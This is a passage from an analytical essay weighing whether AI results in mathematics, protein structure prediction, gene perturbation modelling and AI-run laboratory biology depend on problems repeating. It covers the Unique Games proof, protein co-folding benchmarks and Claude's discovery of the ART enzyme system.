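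In proofs of this kind, the players encode their answers so that the verifier can catch cheating by checking very little. Earlier work relied on the long code and the short code. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked toward a proof for years. She told him that the new proof uses neither code, but "a completely new bizarre code" that is built recursively.

Xie's survey calls the central device a latent alphabet gadget. A toy version of its decoder takes three bits, a, b and c, and outputs c + ab, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. Flipping the bit a changes the output only when b is 1. A linear function, such as a + c, can't behave like this, because any given flip either always changes its output or never does. The verifier can use this difference by adding random flips, called noise.

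The real gadget nests more elaborate decoders inside one another until the noise almost never changes an honest player's output, but any large enough family of linear functions still detects the noise at least an eighth of the time. That lets the proof apply an existing theorem by Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra unchanged.

Much of the rest of the proof is also old. The closest earlier work Xie found to the gadget is a 2018 proposal by Barak, Kothari and Steurer, who tried to reach the same goal with more complicated tests but could not combine them. The model kept the simple test and changed the noise. Xie graded the gadget "new", which means the literature search found no precedent for the object, even if its parts are classical.

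The gadget probably counts as a new concept if the term can include a construction that doesn't simply combine existing ones. A defender of the repetition argument could reply that it is a single new part of a mostly familiar proof, but people would normally credit a mathematician for inventing such a part. It is unclear how well anyone has assessed the gadget, since Moshkovitz gave her impressions on the night of the release and Xie's grade relies on an AI's reading. Moshkovitz also suspects that a more natural proof exists.

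People were also making progress. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that Minzer heard rumors of the AI proof on September 11, and that three computer scientists then rushed to publish their own milestone result.

According to Xie, the model was first working on a different question about approximation and took up the conjecture as a step toward the answer. This is a modest form of choosing a problem, since the conjecture was a famous question that someone else had already stated.

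### 372 results from about 4,000 problems

The quasi-Riemann and Unique Games proofs were among 372 results in the October release. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 open problems. The table shows how the success rate on those problems depends on what counts as a success. The numbers in the second and third rows are approximate because Leech and colleagues give them as percentages of the 372.

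| What counts | Problems | Share of about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Every result in the release | 372 | 9.3% |
| Problem fully solved (63%) | 234 | 5.9% |
| Complete Lean proof at release (42%) | 156 | 3.9% |
| Counterexample (21%) | 78 | 2.0% |

Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, so the figure in the top row was slightly too high. The figure in the third row is probably too low, because OpenAI kept adding Lean proofs. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, though the quasi-Riemann proof did not come from the standard procedure.

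The model still failed on about nine problems in ten. If AI succeeds because problems repeat, those problems should be less like known mathematics than the ones it solved. Someone who didn't know which problems the model had solved would need to compare the two groups to test this, because the overall rate doesn't show whether familiarity made the difference.

The release does bear on another claim, made in an August 2026 essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, that AI's results in mathematics fall into a few limited categories. Results at the time gave this some support. The unit distance result was a counterexample, most of the Erdős problems that AI had solved were obscure, and the zeta bound added to a handful of earlier papers.

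After October, any substantive version of the view is hard to maintain. Nearly four in five of the new results are not counterexamples, and they range across number theory, geometry, algebra, computer science and mathematical physics. Many of them could be called a "combination of known methods", but that category is broad.

Xie's grades give a rough idea of the mix among the 38 prominent results in the survey. Nine are labeled simply "combination", one is labeled "incremental", and the other 28 have labels that include the word "new", often with a qualification such as "leaning". Xie warns that the grades are provisional and that the sample favors famous problems.

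The proof about Thompson's group F, a much-studied infinite collection of symmetries, falls in the middle of the range. The model showed that the group is not amenable, which roughly means that it allows no consistent way of taking averages. The proof applies a 1983 theorem about maps that move every point by at least some fixed distance. Xie found no sign that anyone had used the theorem for this purpose before.

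Another proof concerns how many colors it takes to color the plane so that no two points one unit apart have the same color. Mathematicians knew that the answer was 5, 6 or 7, and the model ruled out 5. The lower limit of 5 had come from a large but finite network of points. The model instead proved that if any such coloring exists, however irregular, then a much more regular one exists with the same number of colors. It then showed that five colors are not enough for the regular kind. Xie graded the link between irregular and regular colorings as new.

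None of the 38 contains what Xie would call a new foundational theory, on the scale of the perfectoid spaces that Peter Scholze introduced in 2012. Such a theory would reorganize a whole field, which is a bigger achievement than a device inside one proof. However, OpenAI had asked its model to solve stated problems, and a person with the same instructions would have little reason to found a new field. The lack of a new theory is therefore weak evidence that the model couldn't produce one.

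### An exotic sphere in four dimensions

Six papers dated December 4 contain an internal OpenAI model's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The news site GeekRadar reports that the main result has a proof in Lean.

In 1982 Michael Freedman proved that any four-dimensional space with certain basic properties of a sphere can be stretched and bent into the ordinary four-dimensional sphere without tearing. The conjecture was that this can always be done smoothly, with no creases or corners. The model constructed "exotic" spheres for which this is impossible.

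John Milnor discovered exotic spheres in seven dimensions in 1956, so the concept is not new. In four dimensions, mathematicians had long had candidates but no way to prove that any of them differed from the ordinary sphere. If the papers contain a new concept, it is most likely in the method for distinguishing an exotic sphere from the ordinary one. The papers are too recent for specialists to have settled whether they contain one.

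### Judging proofs that people can't read

Time alone won't settle such questions, because many of the new proofs are very hard to read. Lean can confirm them, but it doesn't mark which steps contain the idea. Reading the Lean code for the Riemann hypothesis proof at one line a second would take a person more than six months without sleep. A new concept might appear there as one definition among many thousands, with nothing to show that it matters more than the rest.

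Timothy Gowers's measure of a proof's originality is the shortest list of hints from which experts could reconstruct it. This measure can't yet help with most of the October proofs, because somebody has to understand a proof before they can write the hints. The quasi-Riemann proof is an exception because Dunn, Radziwiłł and others spent the following weeks working through it. Dunn therefore had some authority in calling it a synthesis, while the label "new" for most of the other October proofs is closer to a first impression.

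Missing citations make the problem worse because they make borrowed ideas look original. One October paper on the motion of fast charged particles uses an approach closely related to recent work by Cheverry and Ibrahim. Xie found that OpenAI's summary of the model's reasoning cites them six times, but the paper never mentions them. Moshkovitz, by contrast, complained that the Unique Games paper had many citations that were often irrelevant and confusing. She couldn't read the paper without help from an AI model.

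Poor writing can also make a proof look stranger than it is. In Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on AI and mathematics, Chaim Goodman-Strauss says that one paper on tilings has some novel ideas but is "unnecessarily difficult to read". Mihalis Dafermos, an expert on the mathematics of black holes, could not point to a specific error in several papers in his field because they were too vague to check. Daniel Litt suggests treating the release as "raw data" for now. Moshkovitz's sense of "alien craziness" may therefore be partly a reaction to the presentation. A clear rewrite could make the code look more like its predecessors, or it could confirm that the code is new.

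Lean also can't check whether a formal statement matches the one in the paper. Johan Commelin, who directs the project that maintains Lean's main mathematical library, said that some of the October formalizations appeared to prove weaker statements than the papers did. Mowshowitz reports that the Lean community has verified the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

Understanding the proof will take longer. Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on December 1 to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Alpöge expects others to simplify the proof enormously soon. A short version would show whether Claude's chain of theta lifts is essential to the argument, and whether number theorists already had the concepts it depends on.

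## Predicting protein structures and cell responses

Many programs and mathematical problems resemble earlier ones, as we would expect, since people write them. The third premise of the repetition argument is that open-ended science is different because it needs facts and concepts that do not recur. Proteins complicate this premise because, although no text contains the shape of an unstudied protein, that protein usually has relatives with very similar shapes.

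### Why protein shapes recur

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape by experiment can take months or years. Since 1971, researchers have deposited their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank.

Protein shapes recur partly because of common descent. When a gene is duplicated, the two copies accumulate different mutations over millions of years, but natural selection removes most changes that would stop the protein from folding. Myoglobin stores oxygen in muscle, and hemoglobin carries it in blood. A myoglobin chain and a hemoglobin chain now share only about a quarter of their amino acids, yet they fold almost identically.

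The other, physical reason is that a stable chain has to tuck its water-repelling parts inside, and there are only so many ways to do that, so even unrelated proteins can have the same overall fold. Biologists sort the known shapes into between one and two thousand folds, far fewer than the billions of known protein sequences.

AlphaFold2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2020, exploits this recurrence. It first searches databases for relatives of the protein and lines up their sequences. Suppose position 12 is usually positively charged and position 57 negatively charged, but the charges are reversed in some relatives. The two positions probably touch in the folded protein, because changing only one charge would have made them repel. Many such hints narrow down the shape. AlphaFold2 learned to turn them into a structure by training on the Protein Data Bank.

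The program does more than look up the nearest solved structure. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, note that it also works on difficult proteins with no related structure in the archive. It does worse on "orphan" proteins, which lack the evolutionary hints that related sequences provide. It therefore depends most on repetition among sequences, which are far more plentiful than solved structures. Related sequences that have survived evolution are evidence of which changes a protein can tolerate. Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution to design disease target* (2026) describes an atlas of 6.8 billion sequences and 1.1 billion predicted structures.

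### When the bound molecule is unfamiliar

Many drugs are small molecules that fit into a pocket in a protein. AlphaFold 3 and similar "co-folding" models predict the protein's shape together with the position of the small molecule, or ligand. There is no comparable evolutionary record for a newly invented molecule, so these models depend on solved examples for the ligand.

Škrinjar and colleagues tested how much four structure-prediction models depend on similar examples in their training data. Their benchmark, Runs N' Poses, consists of 2,600 complexes of proteins and ligands released after the models' training cutoff of September 30, 2021. For each complex, they found the most similar one in the training data. They scored similarity by multiplying the share of the binding pocket that the two complexes have in common by the overlap between their ligands in shape and chemical features. If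 the pockets match by 80% and the ligands by 50%, the score is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. A complex therefore gets a low score if either its pocket or its ligand is unfamiliar.

A prediction counted as correct if the ligand was within 2 ångströms (2 ten-billionths of a meter) of its measured position and most of its contacts with the protein were right. All four models became less accurate as similarity fell. *Co-folding with a Soup of Representations* (Jang, Kim and Ahn, 2026) gives recent figures for the low-similarity part of the benchmark and scores on a general test that uses the same standard.

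| Model | General test | Low-similarity complexes |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | 61.2% | 28.9% |
| ESMFold2 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| Protenix | 62.7% | 21.1% |

Škrinjar and colleagues tested whether the unfamiliar complexes were simply harder by using docking, an older method that fits a ligand into a given pocket by estimating physical forces. Given the correct pocket, docking did about equally well at every level of similarity, so the physics was no harder in the unfamiliar cases. They also tried copying the ligand's position from the nearest training example. For familiar complexes, this came quite close to AlphaFold 3's accuracy when they judged only the ligand's position.

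More training data of the same kind didn't help much. Boltz-2 trained on over 25,000 more structures than its predecessor, which made more of the test complexes familiar, but it did not noticeably improve on those that remained unfamiliar. Models did better on unfamiliar complexes when the ligand occurs in many different proteins, such as a relative of an amino acid.

This is strong evidence for the second premise in an empirical science, and ordinary tests would not have shown it. About 75% of the ligands in the new complexes had a similarity score above 50%, compared with 87% in PoseBusters, an older benchmark.

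### How unfamiliar a complex can be

Later results show that accuracy depends on which part of a complex is unfamiliar. In *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026) tested models on 489 unpublished ligands of a single coronavirus protein. AlphaFold 3 placed about 70% of them correctly, compared with 40% for a docking program. AlphaFold 3's accuracy had no meaningful link to how closely a ligand resembled those in the training data.

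The protein was familiar, though, since up to 326 of the group's earlier ligands for it were already in public databases. AlphaFold 3 did badly when the protein took an unusual shape, correctly predicting only 4 of the 19 cases with a twisted backbone and none of the 20 in which a loop swung open. It seems to have learned how ligands typically sit in this pocket, which was enough to predict most of them.

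A simple method can also score well when the protein is familiar. *Evaluation of Physics-Based Pose Prediction and the Role of Receptor Flexibility* describes a blind challenge on a viral enzyme in which several co-folding entries got more than 80% of the ligands right. A baseline that fitted each new ligand to the known positions of other ligands got about 70% right.

Yazdani-Jahromi, Padhi and Garibay (2026), in *MIRAGE*, instead varied the information Boltz-2 received about the protein. They tested the model on 50 complexes from protein families with only one structure in their reference collection and 50 from families with many. Given only the protein's own sequence, it succeeded on 2% of the first group and 66% of the second. Adding an alignment of related sequences raised the first group's success rate to 46%, and no complex in that group went from success to failure. The second group's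 rate stayed at 66%.

The model's parameters were the same in both runs, so much of its apparent inability to handle new families came from missing input. That input was itself a record of repetition, because it consisted of the protein's relatives. The model could use relatives supplied with the question, and did not need to have learned many structures from the same family beforehand.

Some of the remaining gap may arise because the unfamiliar families are simply harder to predict. A docking program that learned nothing from any of these families also did worse on the unfamiliar ones, getting 62% correct compared with 86% on the familiar ones. This conflicts somewhat with the docking results of Škrinjar and colleagues, perhaps because the two groups defined familiarity differently.

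Predictions of how strongly a ligand binds show a similar dependence. In one test by Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues, always guessing the protein family's average gave a correlation of 0.56 with the measured strengths, close to the 0.59 of a co-folding model. On families with at most five known structures, a simple statistical model not trained on the family did better than the co-folding model Nesso-1 (0.41 against 0.32).

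Artificial training examples may supply some of the missing repetition. *Pearl* (2025) reports that the success of a model of the same name rose steadily as its training data included a larger share of artificial complexes generated by physics-based calculations. Pearl generally outperformed other models on the least familiar complexes. Its developers still attribute several failures to memorization, including one in which it placed a ligand in a part of the pocket that was more common in the training data.

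Isomorphic Labs (2026), a drug-design company that grew out of Google DeepMind, says its system IsoDDE more than doubles AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the least similar group in Runs N' Poses. From the sequence alone, IsoDDE also located a hidden pocket in the protein cereblon that researchers had only recently found by experiment. If a model can do this well so far from its training data, the earlier decline was partly due to weaknesses in particular models rather than a fixed limit. But the company has kept the system private, so nobody outside can check whether the gain came from a better method or from more data. Scientific American reports that developers of open tools have to guess how to match it. Polaris' *Runs N' Poses*, a public version of the benchmark, has only 76 complexes in its least similar group, so a few lucky predictions would change the score noticeably.

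A chemist can't calculate the similarity score for a new complex, because it requires the ligand's true position. In *Structural Agreement Indicates Prediction Accuracy For Protein-Ligand Co-Folding*, Broster, Popovic and colleagues (2026) found that making 25 predictions and checking whether they agree is a useful substitute. Given a random correct prediction and a random incorrect one, their measure of agreement ranks the correct one higher about 87% of the time, compared with 76% for co-folding models' own confidence score. Agreement was also a better guide than similarity to the training data, so familiarity doesn't determine success by itself. However, a model can still make the same wrong prediction 25 times.

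### Claude's protein binders

Designing a protein is closer to invention than predicting the shape of an existing one. A binder is a protein that sticks to a chosen target, which is also how many medicines work. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), the company reports that two of its models designed binders for 14 of 15 targets. Two outside laboratories, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made the proteins and measured whether they bound. (A sixteenth target clumped together and gave no usable result.)

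| Model and setup | Designs | Bound | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, many targets at once | 390 | 88 | 22.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, many targets at once | 390 | 104 | 26.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, one target at a time | 450 | 158 | 35.1% |

Including some smaller runs, 354 of 1,320 designs bound their targets, or 27%. Anthropic says 10% to 15% is typical in the field, but the comparison is rough because hit rates depend heavily on the target. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) reports that 72 of 90 designs bound the easiest target, an immune receptor called TREM2, and none of 90 bound the hardest.

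A better comparison comes from open competitions that Adaptyv Bio had run on six of the targets. In the tests, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound to RBX1, a protein that helps cells destroy other proteins, as did 9 of 245 comparable competition entries. Claude's hit rate was clearly higher than the entrants' on four targets and about the same on the other two. Claude had some advantages, including a large computing budget and, for four of the competitions, access to the published results.

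Specialized open-source models, not Claude, generated the protein structures, and others proposed amino acid sequences and predicted whether the designs would bind. Claude researched the targets, chose which part of each to aim for, decided how to use the tools, and selected and ranked the final designs. Anthropic's staff made no design decisions during the runs, but they had written about 16,000 words of instructions beforehand, around a third of which was scientific guidance on how experts approach the task.

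The designs were new. For 98% of them, no protein in the Protein Data Bank matched at 30% or more of the aligned amino acids. The method repeated familiar approaches, as in the factoring records, and relied on existing tools, expert advice and targets that mostly had a large literature. It still produced molecules that bound their targets in the laboratory. The tests measured only binding, so it is unknown whether any of the designs would have a useful effect in the body.

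The failures include both an unfamiliar target and a well-known one. Only 3 of 90 designs bound BBF-14, an artificial protein with no evolutionary history, and all three bound rather weakly. None of 90 designs bound maltose-binding protein, a natural and well-known bacterial protein. Its smooth, water-attracting surface offers little to hold on to, a difficulty unrelated to how often the protein appears in the literature.

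Designs for these two targets scored almost as well on the prediction tools as designs for some of the successful targets, so only laboratory tests revealed the failures.

### Adding up the effects of genes

Predicting how a cell responds to a change in its genes has been much less successful. Biologists can make a chosen gene more or less active and then measure how active thousands of others become. Humans have roughly 20,000 genes that code for proteins, so there are about 200 million possible pairs of genes to change, far too many to test. Several groups have trained large models on data from millions of cells, hoping to predict the results of experiments that nobody has done.

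Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven deep-learning models with some deliberately simple rules. For a change to two genes, A and B, one rule just adds up their separate effects:

predicted activity = (activity after A) + (activity after B) − (normal activity)

Suppose a third gene has an activity of 5 in untreated cells, 6 after researchers boost A, and 7 after they boost B. The prediction for boosting both is 6 + 7 − 5 = 8. These values are on a logarithmic scale, so if each step is a doubling, boosting A doubles the third gene's activity, boosting B quadruples it, and the rule predicts that boosting both will raise it eightfold.

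The researchers used data from an experiment that increased the activity of 100 genes individually and 124 genes pairs in a line of leukemia cells. They trained the models on all the single-gene changes and half of the pairs, then tested their predictions for the other 62. Every model had a substantially larger error than the additive rule, which used no data on pairs.

The additive rule can't predict interactions, in which two changes together have an effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects. If the true activity in the example were 11, the rule's prediction would be 3 too low. Complex models were no better at finding interactions than a rule that always predicts no change, even though they should have an advantage here. They seldom predicted that two changes would reinforce each other, and they were usually wrong when they did.

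Some of the models are also said to predict the effect of changing a gene whose effects were not in their training data. None of the deep-learning models consistently did this better than one of the simple rules, which predicts the average response in the training data whichever gene is changed.

The additive rule does well because most effects add up. The researchers identified interactions in only 5,035 of about 124,000 measurements, or 4%. Additivity is therefore a very regular pattern, and it was present in the 62 pairs that the models had trained on, but they still didn't reproduce it as well as simple addition does. So repetition doesn't guarantee that models will succeed, even if they need it.

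### A dispute about the scores

Other groups have found similar results. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) reports that a simple baseline outperformed the leading deep-learning models. *Systema* found that averages did about as well as three established methods across ten datasets.

One objection is that the usual scores favor the wrong models. Suppose that changing a gene strongly affects 20 others and barely affects 980. A score averaged over all 1,000 may favor a model that predicts little change over one that gets most of the 20 right but is slightly off on the rest, even though a biologist would prefer the second model. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues anticipated part of this objection by repeating their test of paired changes with another measure and with only the genes that had changed most. They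 got the same overall result.

*Where Simple Baselines Fail*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that the debate is badly posed because benchmarks mix easy and hard cases. Across nine datasets, simple rules nearly solved about 40% of the cases, so a better model had almost no room to improve on them. Other cases contained a repeatable response that the simple rules did not explain. Averaging over both kinds can hide a better model's advantage on the hard cases.

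Simple rules can also look more accurate than they are when researchers filter the data first. Sun, Zhu and Chen, in *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*, tested a rule that gives each gene its most common response. It was right 62% to 80% of the time on selected benchmark data, but its accuracy fell sharply on the unfiltered data.

*Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, mentions several newer comparisons in which large models do better on some measures, and concludes that "the jury is still out." That seems fair for the field as a whole, though it is a modest result for models that take far more computation to train than an average takes to calculate.

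### Missing data, missing repetition or noise

The gap between proteins and cells could have several causes. The large models had data on millions of cells, so a shortage of cells is not one of them. But much of that data comes from cells that nobody had altered. It shows which genes tend to be active together, but not what happens when someone changes one of them.

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found that training on the large collections of cells beforehand gave only a small benefit. A simple linear model that had first been trained on gene changes in a different line of cells consistently beat all the other methods. Its predictions were better for genes that behaved similarly in the two lines. So responses to gene changes recur from one kind of cell to another, and a model can use this if it has been trained on the right experiments.

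Noise also contributes. Measuring a cell's gene activity this way destroys the cell, so researchers have to compare groups of cells rather than observe the same cell before and after a change. Some attempts to alter a gene also fail, and Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues did not remove those cases from their data. But random noise should not repeat from one measurement to the next, so it can't account for the repeatable responses that *Where Simple Baselines Fail* found unexplained.

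The most likely explanation is that the models lack data on enough different gene changes, which is hard to distinguish from a lack of repetition. Evolution has supplied billions of related protein sequences that researchers only have to read, but they have to perform nearly every relevant experiment on cells themselves. If models still predict less accurately than simple addition after training on gene changes in many more kinds of cell, missing data will no longer be a good explanation.

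## Laboratory findings made with AI

Models that predict how cells respond to genetic changes are limited to data from experiments biologists have already done. A language model connected to a laboratory can get the data it lacks through new experiments, so it is a fairer test of whether AI's success depends on problems repeating.

The table lists three cases in which an AI system proposed an idea or noticed a pattern, and laboratory work then supported it. (Claude's protein binders would fit here too.)

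| Case | Who chose the question | Who ran the experiments | How much the AI tried | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning DNA | OpenAI and Red Queen Bio | Scientists | 57 protocols | 79 times as many clones |
| Making protein without cells | OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks | Robots, with technicians | Over 36,000 mixtures | About 40% lower cost |
| Searching for new enzyme systems | Anthropic's scientists | Anthropic's scientists | 3,564 candidate gene families | An enzyme system with an unknown function |

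### Cloning DNA more efficiently

To clone a gene, biologists join it to a small ring of DNA called a plasmid and get bacteria to take up the ring. The bacteria then copy the ring as they multiply. Much of the DNA is wasted, because many pieces never join and most of the finished rings never enter a cell. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes an attempt to reduce this waste with GPT-5. OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, chose the task and the measure of success, which was the number of correct clones from a fixed amount of DNA.

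GPT-5 proposed 44 versions of the joining step over five rounds, and received the best results from each round before proposing the next. It also proposed 13 versions of the uptake step, all at once. Scientists ran the experiments and uploaded the data. The prompts stayed the same and nobody changed the model's ideas, though testing some of them had to wait until the laboratory could get the ingredients.

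The researchers measured each version only once at first, so some of the best early results were probably luck. If none of the 44 versions were better than the standard method and random error had a standard deviation of 30%, the best of them would still typically look about 66% better. When the researchers retested the top eight, many of the gains shrank. One version from the fifth round held up, giving 2.6 times as many clones as the standard method in three independent experiments.

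One good result in the last round can't show that GPT-5 had learned from the first four, and some of the feedback the model received was noise. OpenAI also says the fixed prompts kept the model trying new ideas when refining the good ones might have worked better.

The best version of the uptake step gave 36 times as many clones. If the two gains were fully independent, they would multiply to about 94, which is close to the measured total of 79. Nearly all of the total gain comes from the uptake step, where GPT-5's idea was simply to concentrate the cells before adding the DNA. The cells tolerated this well, although biologists generally consider them too fragile for such rough handling.

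This counts slightly against the repetition argument. A model that only followed the most common pattern in its training data would have recommended the usual careful handling of the cells. But researchers had already reported a similar method that concentrates the cells at an earlier stage, and GPT-5 had 13 tries.

The idea behind the smaller gain is more original. GPT-5 added two proteins to the joining step. One, gp32, keeps loose ends of DNA from tangling, and the other, RecA, helps each end find its match. Biologists knew both proteins well and had studied how they interact. Either one improved an existing method for copying DNA, but nobody had found that they helped each other in that method. OpenAI knows of no earlier laboratory method that relies on the two working together.

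This is recombination, and the gain is not unusually large, since an earlier protein additive had improved the same kind of reaction about 2.5-fold. The result is interesting because either protein alone made the reaction worse than the standard method, so someone who tested one change at a time would have rejected both. GPT-5 had to propose them as a pair, which is much easier for a system that has some idea of what each protein does than for one that tries additives at random.

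OpenAI's explanation of why the pair works is still a hypothesis. The experiments show that the reaction needs both proteins, but they don't show that the proteins act the way OpenAI proposes. OpenAI also says that the improvements are specific to its set-up, and it doesn't expect the new joining method to compete for most purposes with the standard one, which is simpler and more robust.

### A cheaper recipe for protein

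People did the laboratory work in the cloning study, and this limited GPT-5 to a few dozen ideas. In a separate project, OpenAI connected the model to a laboratory run largely by robots at Ginkgo Bioworks in Boston. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that the system tested more than 36,000 different mixtures in two months, or around 600 a day.

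The mixtures were for cell-free protein synthesis, which takes the protein-making machinery out of cells and runs it in a test tube. The aim was to lower the cost of making a standard test protein, and the best mixture made it for about 40% less than a benchmark from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford. Jewett called the result "a pretty big deal", and the improved mixture is now on sale.

It is unclear how much of this was due to GPT-5, because robots that can run 600 tests a day would help almost any method of choosing mixtures. The robots couldn't have tried every mixture, since even ten ingredients at five concentrations each allow 5¹⁰ mixtures, or nearly 10 million, and 36,000 tests would cover less than half a percent of them. Something has to choose which mixtures to test, but statistical programs with no chemical knowledge built in can do that too. To find out what GPT-5's knowledge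 added, researchers would have to compare it with one of those programs, using the same robots and the same number of tests.

GPT-5 didn't always plan well. When the team gave it access to new ingredients, it tried to fit in as many as possible and specified a negative amount of water. Ginkgo's technicians ran the experiments anyway, using a slightly larger total volume, so the loop depended on some human judgment. Scientific American describes this as a moment of unexpected novelty, but it could equally be called an arithmetic mistake that people had to repair.

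The project contributed few new concepts, since its main product is a better recipe for a known process. But it produced many new empirical facts, because nobody could have looked up the yield of each mixture beforehand. If the repetition argument is that AI is no use where the answer has to come from new experiments, this case is evidence against it.

But the problem also suited AI. Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, calls designing the best experiment a "hard-hard problem", because a good answer is hard to find and hard to recognize. The team made good answers easier to recognize by choosing a protein that glows green, so a machine could immediately detect whether a mixture had worked. OpenAI chose cloning for similar reasons, since it has a clear number to improve and each experiment takes only a day or two.

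### Repeats in the DNA of viruses

In the third case, the AI had no number to maximize. On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced a new biology laboratory and its first result. Anthropic says in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude made the discovery autonomously, "with only high-level direction from our scientists."

The comparison in the title is to CRISPR, a defense that bacteria use against viruses. The bacteria store short pieces of viral DNA between identical repeats and use RNA copies of those pieces to recognize the same viruses later. Biologists turned this defense into the best-known tool for editing genes.

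Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the search ran for 21.5 hours without human input. The "950 agents" in headlines were 949 sessions of one model, Claude Mythos 5. One agent planned and carried out a task while another reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks as they went. They collected about 200,000 groups of enzymes, scored 3,564 families of genes that might work alongside them, and sent 19 reports to the scientists.

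The announced finding came from a side investigation. While reading the raw DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme, an agent wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems, searched the literature and filed a report. Anthropic calls the enzymes array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART. They occur in bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and each comes with a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 evenly spaced repeats.

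In Anthropic's paper on the finding, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain why ordinary software could have missed it. Programs that search DNA databases sort results by features chosen in advance, so they overlook any other kind of oddity. Human experts have had to spot those, but they can't read billions of sequences.

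Anthropic's scientists found in the laboratory that the row of repeats produces a set of distinct short RNAs. The same RNAs appear in large amounts in data that others had already published on a phage that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria. Fifteen minutes after infection, according to Constantin, they made up as much as 8% of all the virus's RNA. A virus is unlikely to make so much of something it doesn't use, so the system probably has a function. The scientists had not shown that the enzyme is active or that it is connected to those RNAs. The function was still unknown in the late-October revision of Anthropic's announcement, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026).

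The DNA was already in a database, so the pattern was a new observation about old data. The RNAs from the laboratory tests are a new empirical fact in the stricter sense. The work has produced no new concept so far, because biologists already had names for every part of the system.

A defender of the repetition argument could also say that the method was familiar. Odd repeats near an enzyme led to CRISPR, one of the most famous discoveries in modern biology, and that story appears thousands of times in the literature used to train the model. Yoon and colleagues traced Claude's observation to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. The objection seems right, but a human biologist who noticed the repeats would also have thought of CRISPR, and that wouldn't count against the biologist's work.

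The success rate is harder to judge, because the agents filed 19 reports and the announcement covers only one enzyme family. If the other reports also describe real systems, the search was very productive, but if most are false leads, the scientists did much of the selecting.

### Who discovered it?

The announcement annoyed some biologists. In a widely shared post, the biologist Lucas Harrington argued that it is often easy to spot an odd group of genes with repeats nearby, and that a real discovery means working out what the system does (*When can we say AI made a scientific discovery?*, MIT Technology Review, summarized in *Media Monitor*, 2026). The head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post.

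MIT Technology Review largely agreed. It said the agents had helped with laboratory grunt work, which is useful but not a discovery. It considered cutting 200,000 candidates down to a few worth exploring legitimate science, and found it notable that a general-purpose chatbot can do this. It partly blamed AI companies for presenting their systems as discoverers in their own right rather than as tools, like microscopes or supercomputers. Some scientists think that framing gets science wrong, because new knowledge usually comes from many people working together with a growing collection of tools. That framing also leaves only two possible verdicts on any result, breakthrough or bust.

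Comparing the agents to a microscope understates what they did, because they decided where to look next and searched the literature to find out whether anyone had seen the same thing before. Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, calls the work a major advance because the AI did it mostly on its own. Still, people chose the family of enzymes and did the laboratory tests. A graduate student who had done the agents' share of the work would probably expect to be an author of the paper, but might not expect to be the only one.

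Duede and Friedman argue in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery* that a discovery depends on dealing successfully with a gap in knowledge, not on the discoverer's mental capacities. Some philosophers disagree, holding that a discoverer needs mental capacities that AI systems lack, such as general understanding of a field or awareness of one's own reasoning. Even by Duede and Friedman's standard, the ART result is only part of a discovery, because the most important gap, what the system is for, is still open.

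A second complaint was that the pattern wasn't new. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had already found it. Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) reports the team's claim that it had studied these structures since 2022, and Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes the earlier work as unpublished doctoral research. If the work was unpublished, the agent's literature search could not have found it.

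According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mestre said his team had been sharing its research with Claude. He wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from his conversations, which is a more serious claim than a dispute over who was first. Anthropic denies this, but Mestre has stopped using Claude.

Which of them is right matters a great deal for the repetition argument. If the team's notes had reached the model through training, the finding could be a case of contamination, like the Erdős problem whose solution was in a 1977 paper. If they had not, Claude found the pattern independently. The earlier work in Copenhagen would still have priority, but a result that exists only in an unpublished thesis is as new to the model as one that nobody has found.

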